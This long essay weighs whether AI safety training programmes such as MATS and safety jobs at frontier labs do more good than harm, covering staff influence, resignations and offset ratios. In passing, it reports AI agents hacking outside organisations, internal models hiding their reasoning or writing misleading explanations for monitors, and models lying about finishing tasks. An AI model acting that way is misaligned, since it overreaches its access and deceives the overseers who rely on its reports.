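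| How bad behaviour develops during training | Run smaller experiments on open models | Saved versions from a frontier model's training |
| Monitoring for misuse | Design monitors and try them on open models | The deployed model's internal signals and real user traffic |
| Changing how a company trains its models | Suggest methods and publish evidence | A job there, or staff willing to make the change |

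Only the last type usually requires someone to be on the staff. For the others, a lab can choose to share what outsiders need, though it may be reluctant to share user traffic or unreleased models. A graduate who plans to work mainly on open models would need a reason other than access to take a lab job, such as the colleagues or the chance to get a method into a product.

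## Whether safety staff change company decisions or are changed by them

Some people also join a frontier lab hoping to influence what it does. A safety researcher might persuade managers to delay a dangerous model, or warn the public if they refuse. Critics expect that years of lab pay and friendships will instead change what the researcher believes or is willing to say. 80,000 Hours tells readers that influence over a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus if the work is useful anyway.

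Both kinds of influence are hard to see from outside. A company that delays a launch may have planned the delay before any employee objected, and an employee who becomes less worried about AI may have heard good arguments. The table lists the evidence that would be most useful for identifying each kind of influence.

| Kind of influence | What would be good evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Staff advise on a release | Their written advice from before the decision, alongside what the company did |
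| Staff hold up a launch | A costly delay or cancellation that followed their objection and that managers hadn't already planned |
| Staff inform outsiders | A regulator, evaluator or politician who acted on something only employees knew |
| Staff resign, together or in public | A change that the company had refused to make before they left |
| Pay and equity affect staff | Employees with a lot of equity objecting less often than similar colleagues with little |
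| Social ties affect staff | Changes in people's stated views after joining, compared with people who turned down similar offers |
| Confidentiality terms affect staff | The wording of the contracts, and criticism that appears once people are free of them |
| The company reassigns staff | Job records that show people moving from safety to product work, and whether they asked to |
| The company uses staff to look careful (safety-washing) | Recruits who joined because of the safety team and had a false idea of its power |

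Labs have published very little of this. Outsiders mostly have to rely on resignations, open letters, anonymous interviews and the companies' own statements.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In autumn 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned and then replaced the board. This is probably the clearest case of staff overturning a decision at a frontier lab. A safety team can't make a threat on that scale without colleagues elsewhere in the company.

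OpenAI's safety staff had much less success a few months later. The company had publicly promised 20% of its compute to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The team reportedly did not receive the promised compute. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

The departures drew attention to the exit agreements OpenAI asked staff to sign. According to 80,000 Hours, staff risked losing their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and the agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry. Disclosure therefore changed a company policy, although the resignations had not saved the team. Because of these agreements, we also can't assume that people who left before then and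 stayed silent were content.

Soon after those agreements ended, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. They also asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

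### Advice and delayed launches

The best recent evidence that staff can stop a release also comes from OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company announced it was scrapping the release of a next-generation model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI company's culture is broken*, a news story republished by Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models.

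Giving up a release is expensive, so this is stronger evidence than a promise to take safety seriously. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, and the researchers might have had less success without it. During tests earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had since notified more than 100 organisations about rogue activity by its agents.

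An earlier delay didn't last long. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A source had already told Axios that researchers inside the labs were very concerned after the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Astra was publicly available by 9 September. By then, OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

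Anthropic's record is mixed too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei's examples of costly decisions included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's counterexamples included $500 billion of compute deals and a new version of the company's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

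Neither list includes what the safety staff advised. Leaders who care about safety might have delayed Mythos without being asked, and staff might have argued for keeping the old commitment and lost. To learn how much influence the staff have, we would need to know how often managers followed their advice when following it was expensive.

### Letters from staff

Even when staff persuade one company to refuse something, a competitor may accept it. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the US Defense Department's terms for using Claude, and the department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. While OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating the same arrangement, hundreds of their employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter may have affected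 the terms, but OpenAI still announced its own deal within hours of the department's move against Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the agreement left broad room for military use.

A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. In it, staff at several labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. The list of signatories saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

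Company leaders largely agreed with the many staff who signed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it too. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff changed their leaders' minds, though it is good evidence that many of them want a way to slow down.

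The anonymous signatures may be more informative. On the first day, 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously even though their own leaders supported the letter. Some people are private, but we should expect even fewer to sign openly when their chief executive opposes a letter.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) gave a more alarming account, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to control, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations of it for the people monitoring them.

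Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said the executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

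Because the sources were anonymous, we can't tell what share of staff agree with them or how many work on safety. Their willingness to talk suggests that some employees lack confidence in raising the matter internally. Politicians responded quickly to the article. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Congressional hearings would be much better evidence that informing outsiders works.

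Safety staff can also lose their jobs at a lab for sharing information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) mentions three safety researchers whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed that year for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The coverage doesn't make clear whether they were trying to warn anyone about a danger, but their colleagues will presumably be more careful about what they share.

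### Outside reviewers

Companies can also let outsiders examine what employees know. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The three reviewers, who work at METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They called their review relatively lightweight and lacked the access Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. According to thezvi, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

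Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after the company gave them feedback, but kept all their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned what the reviewers concluded.

METR got far more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk. Its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

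Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. Safety staff face a similar trade-off, since working at a lab often means knowing more about its models but being less free to describe them.

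### Resignations

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

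Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly supported parts of what he said and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of public criticism before.

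Coxon's post had a larger visible effect than most. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He also said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, and Altman endorsed the plan, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (Business Standard, 2026).

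The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei had signed the July letter well before the resignation, and the labs were already dealing with the hacking incidents. There is also no good evidence yet that development has slowed. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Amodei made his appeal during METR's assessment, so the assessment was too early to show any effect.

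Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, so he may well have held a capabilities role. When a capabilities researcher quits in protest, the company loses some of the work they objected to, but when a safety researcher quits, it loses someone who might have objected to the next launch.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a few weeks later is an example of this. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he left because he thought OpenAI relied on fixing problems after they appeared and wasn't taking enough care. In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its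 monitoring.

Robinson admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". If he is right, each one will probably attract less attention than the last. 80,000 Hours thinks complaining internally, whistleblowing or resigning will often make no difference and could backfire, but that employees who take problems seriously can still help build a more careful culture.

Staff who resign together can start a rival company as well as protest. Seven OpenAI staff did this in 2021, when they left to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. Two years later Anthropic introduced its scaling policy, which seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. A defender of lab jobs can count that as influence on the whole industry, while a critic can reply that the same resignations added another company to the AI race.

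### Pay, colleagues and freedom to speak

Lab employees usually receive part of their pay as equity, which loses value if the company falls behind. Someone who recommends cancelling a launch may therefore be recommending a pay cut for themselves and their colleagues. The sums involved have grown. Anthropic went public this autumn, after reports that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. 80,000 Hours also warns about "golden handcuffs": pay packages often reward people for staying, and some employees leave later than they think they should.

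Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic, took this problem seriously but accepted the equity for the time being. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for his own security, family and freedom to choose later jobs. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if the shares fell, and to reconsider the equity if his role gave him more influence over safety decisions.

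Another Anthropic employee replied that equity barely affected their judgement, and that they worried more about the influence of their friends, their status and the pleasure of being an insider. A sceptic pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. Both could be right. But the employee's answer hardly helps the labs' case, because it is harder for someone to replace all their friends than to sell their shares.

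There is little evidence that working at a lab makes people less worried about AI risk. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that it could, but the organisation thinks people are unlikely to reverse their views completely at companies that already take the risks somewhat seriously. Marks wrote that Anthropic's more senior employees are more concerned. That counts against the idea that people lose their worries as they rise, though the most worried people may have joined first. It also doesn't show whether concern changes what they do at work.

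Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so readers will be able to see if they change. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he negotiated the freedom to write about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected some pressure, and said that if he couldn't write as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

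He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He still joined Anthropic because he thought it probably did more good than harm overall, and that particular people could do good there even if it didn't. But he was wary of any case for the company that depends on it doing the right thing when doing so would be commercially crippling, which is when safety staff would most need influence.

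### Transfers and safety-washing

A company can weaken its safety work without changing anyone's mind, by reassigning staff or closing their team. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The closures don't show whether the members went on to other safety work, but alumni records that follow people for several years could.

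Pressure on safety staff can start before they are hired. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks to try out for other roles. It advises employees to watch for changes in their work and to act if the job no longer has the effect they wanted.

Calvin's list gives some support to critics who accuse labs of safety-washing. After Claude hacked outside organisations, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. People are more likely to believe such an explanation from a company with a strong reputation for safety.

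But safety staff can also damage their company's image. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to attract cautious recruits. Robinson's position was more awkward, because he spent years producing the reports that accompanied each OpenAI launch and then concluded that the company wasn't careful enough. Those reports gave outsiders facts they could use against OpenAI, but they probably also reassured customers.

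Carlsmith worried that taking the job would make people trust Anthropic too much, so he published his disagreements with the company when he joined. Other graduates could do the same, but far fewer people would hear about a junior researcher's reservations than would hear that more alumni of a safety programme had joined Anthropic.

### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at frontier labs as "it's complicated". It thinks some people could do more good at a lab than anywhere else, but tells readers to avoid jobs that mainly speed up AI development unless they feel very good about the company's leadership. It also argues that turning down a harmful job probably makes a difference even if someone else would take it, because a company usually offers a job to the person it thinks will do it best.

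It considers lab jobs most suitable for people who understand the risks very well, question what they hear and resist social pressure better than most. It advises anyone who takes one to keep friends and savings outside the company, and suggests that safety researchers or engineers might spend some of their working time with an outside research group. It also warns that a candidate's future colleagues, however honest, work there partly because they believe in the company, so the company's expensive decisions are a better guide than anything those colleagues say.

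80,000 Hours last revised the page substantially in August 2024, so some of its comparisons between companies are out of date. For example, 80,000 Hours praises Anthropic there for leading the way on scaling policies, but Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The advice is more critical of the labs than that connection might suggest.

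### Questions to ask about an offer

A graduate with an offer can find out more about one team than any outsider can about a whole company. People who have left the team will often answer more frankly than its manager.

1. **What has the team published, and what has the company stopped it from publishing?** Ask how long approval takes and who gives it. If every paper reports a success, ask what happened to the failures.
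2. **Who can overrule the team, and when did they last do it?** Ask about the most recent launch that the team wanted to delay. If nobody can name a time when the company accepted a real cost on the team's advice, assume that the job carries little influence over releases.
3. **Can managers move you to other work without your agreement?** Ask where people who left the team in the past two years went, and what would happen to you if the company closed it. Try to get the main task and any promise of compute in writing.
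4. **What will you have to sign, now and when you leave?** Have a lawyer check for any ban on criticising the company and for ways it could cancel your equity or stop you from selling it. Ask whether you could take a safety concern to the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator.
5. **Could you afford to quit in your first year?** Work out your budget as if the shares were worth nothing.
6. **What event would make you leave?** Possible answers include a release that goes ahead despite the team's written objection, a year spent mostly on product work, or the company dropping a safety commitment that persuaded you to join. Write your answer down before you start and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI, because you may later be tempted to change it.

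## Weighing capabilities hires against safety hires

Unlike a graduate weighing one offer, a funder has to consider everyone a programme trains, including the few who take capabilities roles. Defenders of the programmes argue that a programme can send some people into capabilities and still do good, because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. Many useful problems in a small field are still untouched, so each extra person should make more difference there than in a larger one.

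### The argument from neglect

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a reader worried that training programmes speed up the arrival of powerful AI by supplying people to capabilities teams. A commenter replied with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered the new ratio much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of MATS's fellows would go into capabilities.

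The hypothetical safety field is realistic in size, though a little small. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that the real field had 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical. Kidd's estimate is higher, at 2,000 to 4,000.

The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers can improve even if a programme does very little for safety. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 900 people to capabilities and only 100 to safety, the ratio would still fall slightly, from 10:1 to 9.9:1. It improves whenever a programme adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Anyone who treats a better ratio as success therefore assumes that one safety researcher makes up for ten capabilities researchers.

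That assumption is correct in one simple model. Suppose it takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work to build dangerously powerful AI. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, that takes ten years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With 500 more people on each side, the AI arrives almost six months sooner, but the 1,500 safety researchers have done about 14,300 researcher-years of work by then. If risk depends only on the total amount of safety work, the programme has helped a lot.

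Risk probably also depends on how much time is available and whether the new safety researchers do useful work. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and some research has to happen in sequence, so extra staff can't fully make up for the lost six months. If all 500 new researchers work on problems that turn out not to matter, the useful total falls to about 9,500 researcher-years, and the programme has made things worse despite the better ratio.

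### The offset ratio

A more direct approach is to estimate how many added capabilities researchers one added safety researcher cancels out. This number is the offset ratio, *k*. If a programme adds *S* people to safety and *C* people to capabilities, it does more good than harm when:

*S* × *k* > *C*

With 500 people on each side, *k* has to be greater than 1. With 100 in safety and 900 in capabilities, it has to be greater than 9.

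In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and by its estimate one safety researcher would offset five.

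A 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* put *k* closer to 100, though its author thought 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter presumably worked at MATS, since they wrote "our alumni" when giving its ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. Neither estimate came with a calculation, and the figure rose at least tenfold in three years, so it is clearly a rough guess.

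The point about image generation is also weaker for MATS alumni than for capabilities researchers in general. An alumnus who joins a frontier lab's pretraining team works on the systems that MATS worries about. If that person does as much harm as ten typical capabilities researchers, the 2023 estimate of 5 to 10 falls to between 0.5 and 1 for such hires.

Some capabilities hires may do less harm because of their training. The commenter who came up with the hypothetical 10,000 researchers suggested that people who know about AI safety might be more willing to switch to safety work if new evidence appeared. The commenter guessed that this benefit was larger than the risk that they would misuse technical ideas learned from safety research.

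*S* and *C* should count only the people whose careers the programme changed. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. It also tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI by advertising mostly within the safety community, expecting applicants to know the basics of AI safety, and paying much less than an industry internship.

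If MATS was right, *C* could be negative. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in safety and ten in capabilities, but without the programme 60 would have worked in safety and 20 in capabilities. The programme has then added 20 people to safety and taken ten out of capabilities, so it does good at any positive value of *k*. If only three of the 100 would otherwise have gone into capabilities, the programme has added seven people to capabilities, and it does good only if *k* is more than 0.35. A near-miss study could show which case is closer to the truth.

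### What if many of the safety jobs do no good?

If we take MATS's ratio of 8:1 as the programme's effect, the programme does more good than harm whenever *k* is greater than one eighth. MATS's lowest estimate of *k* is 5, which is 40 times that threshold. A critic who rejected this conclusion by disputing only *k* would have to believe that one capabilities hire does more harm than eight safety hires do good.

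Critics usually argue instead that much of what gets counted as safety work is useless or harmful. The table shows how large *k* would have to be if that were true of half the safety jobs. In each row, *k* is the value of a useful safety hire, and the harm is measured in typical capabilities hires.

| What the eight safety hires do | The programme gains if | *k* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| All eight are useful | 8*k* > 1 | 0.125 |
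| Four are useful and four have no effect | 4*k* > 1 | 0.25 |
| Four are useful and four each do as much harm as one capabilities hire | 4*k* > 1 + 4 | 1.25 |
| Four are useful and four each do as much harm as five capabilities hires | 4*k* > 1 + 20 | 5.25 |
| Four are useful and four each do as much harm as a useful one does good | 4*k* > 1 + 4*k* | No value is enough |

The result barely changes if some of the jobs achieve nothing. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* predicted that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Another replied that people in the field have very little of their impact through research, and that helping others to understand the situation matters more. Even if the first commenter is right and those people achieve nothing, *k* only has to be more than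 a quarter.

Harmful jobs matter much more. Besides the worry that lab safety research speeds up AI, one commenter argued that better safety methods may not make anyone safer, because a company might always deploy systems slightly more powerful than its methods can handle, say at 110% of the safe limit. Better methods would raise that limit, but the company would then deploy more powerful systems and still exceed it, when the stakes were much higher.

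In the last row of the table, raising *k* doesn't help because the harmful jobs become more harmful as the useful ones become more useful. Whether *k* is 10 or 100 therefore matters much less than whether safety jobs do good, and people disagree most about safety jobs at frontier labs.

Lab jobs alone probably couldn't reverse the result for MATS, though. By Kidd's late-2025 figures, at most 27% of the alumni who work on safety do so at frontier labs, or roughly two in every eight. If the other six are useful and *k* is 5, each lab safety job would have to do as much harm as 14.5 capabilities hires to bring the programme down to breaking even, which is almost three times as much harm as each of the other safety jobs does good. A critic could believe this, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that lab safety work does slightly more harm than good.

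The calculation is less reassuring for Anthropic's own fellowship. More than a third of its past fellows took safety jobs at the company, so whether the programme does good depends much more directly on the value of safety work there.

### When one person outweighs a cohort

These calculations treat people in the same kind of job as interchangeable, but a few alumni can have far more effect than the rest. Suppose a cohort puts 80 people into safety and ten into capabilities, and *k* is 5. On balance, the cohort offsets the work of 390 capabilities researchers. If one more member founds a company that does as much harm as 1,000 capabilities researchers, the cohort has done more harm than good.

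How much this should worry a funder depends on how likely it is. If the chance is 10% for each cohort, the expected loss is 100 out of the 390, so the programme is still worthwhile. The chance would have to reach 39% to cancel the benefit. But a good record can't rule out a serious risk, because a programme with a 10% chance per cohort has about a 35% chance of producing no such founder in ten cohorts.

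In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Coefficient Giving grantmaker Asya Bergal argued that small efforts can have very large benefits, since someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI risk may add that friend's whole career to the field. In her team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the team surveyed people who were doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would mostly have missed people whom the same programmes had nudged into ordinary capabilities work.

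Adam Scholl, the commenter alarmed by Kidd's mistaken 27% figure, helped recruit at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops between 2018 and 2020, partly because he hoped to multiply his own impact. The participant he most clearly influenced had decided to work on AI safety by the end of their conversations. A few months later that person took a capabilities job at OpenAI, and they were still doing capabilities work when Scholl told the story in late 2025.

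Scholl called this "paradoxical impact", comparing it to a drug that acts on the right part of the body but has the opposite of the intended effect. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. More broadly, he argued that organisers spend a few hours or days with someone who may then work for decades, so they have great influence but know little about how the person will use it. He also wondered whether people who are easiest to persuade quickly might be more easily confused about strategy.

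One participant's case can't establish how common this is, but it does undermine the idea that an organiser can judge a programme by how many people it persuades to care about AI risk. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd replied that OpenAI's reputation among safety researchers wasn't as bad at the time, and acknowledged that companies hiring MATS alumni today might later be seen the same way.

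Founders can have even larger effects. Two founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, previously worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, according to the notes for their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu didn't come from a fellowship, so the company isn't evidence about fellowship alumni. It does show that people can learn about AI in organisations close to the safety field and then use that knowledge to speed up AI development.

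Matthew Barnett, another co-founder, doesn't accept that speeding up AI is necessarily harmful. He thinks both sides have reasonable arguments but that none is decisive. If he is right that acceleration can be good, capabilities hires might not need offsetting. Most people who fund safety programmes would disagree, since they think AI's risks are serious.

Kidd and Oliver Habryka argued about how many more companies like Mechanize the field would produce. Habryka thought that young people encouraged to start a safety organisation would, by default, build training environments only loosely related to safety and sell them to big labs. He imagined a company advertising an environment for navigating Wikipedia as a way to reduce hallucinations, though it would mainly make models more capable. He guessed that such companies do harm, but he wasn't confident.

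Kidd knew of only two start-ups of this kind with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered in November 2025 that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two. An updated count would already be a useful test of his prediction.

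Another commenter in that discussion defended environments that teach models to behave better. Current models often lie about whether they have finished a task, which makes deliberate deception hard to spot. If training made these ordinary lies rare, any that remained would be a clearer warning of deliberate deception. Habryka agreed that some environments could help but expected labs to use most of them as general training material.

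Whether encouraging founders does good depends on how much good or harm each organisation does, as well as how many there are. With 150 safety organisations and two harmful start-ups, each start-up would have to do as much harm as 75 average safety organisations do good to cancel out the benefits. Kidd thought a start-up would find it hard to do that much damage, because the whole economy is already putting so much effort into AI capabilities. He made an exception for a new frontier lab, and wasn't sure about Mechanize and Calaveras.

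A commenter called Cleo objected to treating safety founders like ordinary start-up founders. Investors can back many risky companies because they can lose only what they put into each one, while one success can pay for all the failures. A safety organisation can do as much harm as good, so backing many risky founders doesn't guarantee a good result overall. This is a strong reason for funders to examine each founder's judgement, but it doesn't show that most safety start-ups are dangerous.

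Rare successes are just as hard to count fairly. Marius Hobbhahn, who says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, told Bergal that he also owed a lot to personal grants, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him to try, and donors who provided the starting capital. If MATS and each of those donors claimed all of Apollo's impact, they would count it several times.

### Whether to blame the field for the labs

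The largest possible harm is that people worried about AI risk helped to create the frontier labs. *Ego, Fear and Money* (New York Times, 2023) reported that many of the labs' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that, loosely speaking, all three companies came out of efforts to bring people into work on existential risk. The commenter thought those efforts had probably done far more harm than good if they were responsible for the labs, but wasn't sure they deserved the blame.

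Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same efforts gave the field a public record of having worried about AI for a long time and for unselfish reasons, and made it one of the few places people turn to when deciding what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration. He still found it plausible, though not obvious, that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

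Bergal largely agreed with his reasoning but was more optimistic. She doubted that the absence of the labs would have delayed AI long enough for society to prepare much better. She thought a world without the movement would face the same dangers with less understanding and less useful time to prepare. But she accepted that capacity building can do serious harm, for example by giving power to people who make the field worse, and cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whose company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

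Habryka is right that the accounting has to be consistent. A defender can't credit the movement with today's public concern about AI while blaming the labs on others, and a critic can't do the reverse. But consistency doesn't settle the argument, and alumni surveys can't either, because it depends on what would have happened without the movement, which both sides have to imagine. Someone who thinks Google or another company would soon have built similar systems will see little harm in the labs' founding, while someone who thinks the founders started a race that could have waited ten years will see a disaster.

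A funder deciding whether to support MATS next year doesn't have to resolve this. All three labs existed before MATS began in late 2021, so the programme can't have caused their founding. Bergal also argued that future acceleration would probably be much smaller than any in the past, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

That argument is persuasive for a typical alumnus who joins a large capabilities team, but less so for someone with an unusual ability to start companies or find new training methods. Habryka thinks some kinds of capacity building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. He favours programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand AI accurately. A funder who shares his view would look at where a programme's most influential alumni have gone before looking at its average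 alumnus.

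## What lab hiring does to programmes and to organisations outside the labs

Lab hiring also affects people who never work at a lab. Lab employees mentor many fellows and so help decide who gets into a programme. Labs compete with non-profits, governments and universities for the few people experienced enough to supervise newcomers.

### How mentors, selection and jobs reinforce each other

MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust". For the winter 2024–25 programme, its staff picked advisers, the advisers picked mentors, the mentors picked fellows, and the fellows often picked their own projects. Staff kept some oversight at every stage. The process lets MATS support research areas where its staff have little expertise, but the research it supports tends to reflect the priorities of the field's established researchers, many of whom work at frontier labs.

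Mentors choose the people their own projects need. According to MATS, mentors of interpretability streams in summer 2026 gave most weight to maths and research skills, while mentors of control and oversight streams preferred software engineers with good soft skills. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted a mentor's interest in an applicant better than any other type of reference.

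The same mentors then help fellows find work. In the 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional contacts, and 21 that a mentor's reference had helped. When those mentors work at a lab, the programme can produce the kind of researcher labs like to hire, even if nobody plans it.

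Some alumni later return as mentors or staff, forming a loop. Kidd is an alumnus of MATS. According to an archived MATS page, Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow in winter 2022–23 under Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. He then founded Apollo Research, which MATS listed among its mentors' employers by the summer 2026 round. Apollo now also inspects OpenAI's models, so the loop doesn't only supply the labs. MATS doesn't seem to have published how many mentors are alumni or what share of fellows have a mentor at a lab, so it's hard to say how strong the loop is.

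One critic of Kidd's post on founders complained that MATS had dropped two mentors who worked on the hard problems of alignment and taken on many who worked on easier but useless problems. Kidd replied that both mentors did important research, and that MATS had made a tough decision using advice from an expert committee and feedback from fellows. The critic called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. He has a point, because a committee of established researchers is unlikely to correct a mistake that most of the field is making. But MATS would need staff with excellent research judgement to overrule its experts safely, and Habryka thought the lack of such staff was its biggest problem.

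### Whether MATS fellows have improved

In November 2025 Kidd wrote that MATS's bar had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished by this claim and thought the typical fellow had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts.

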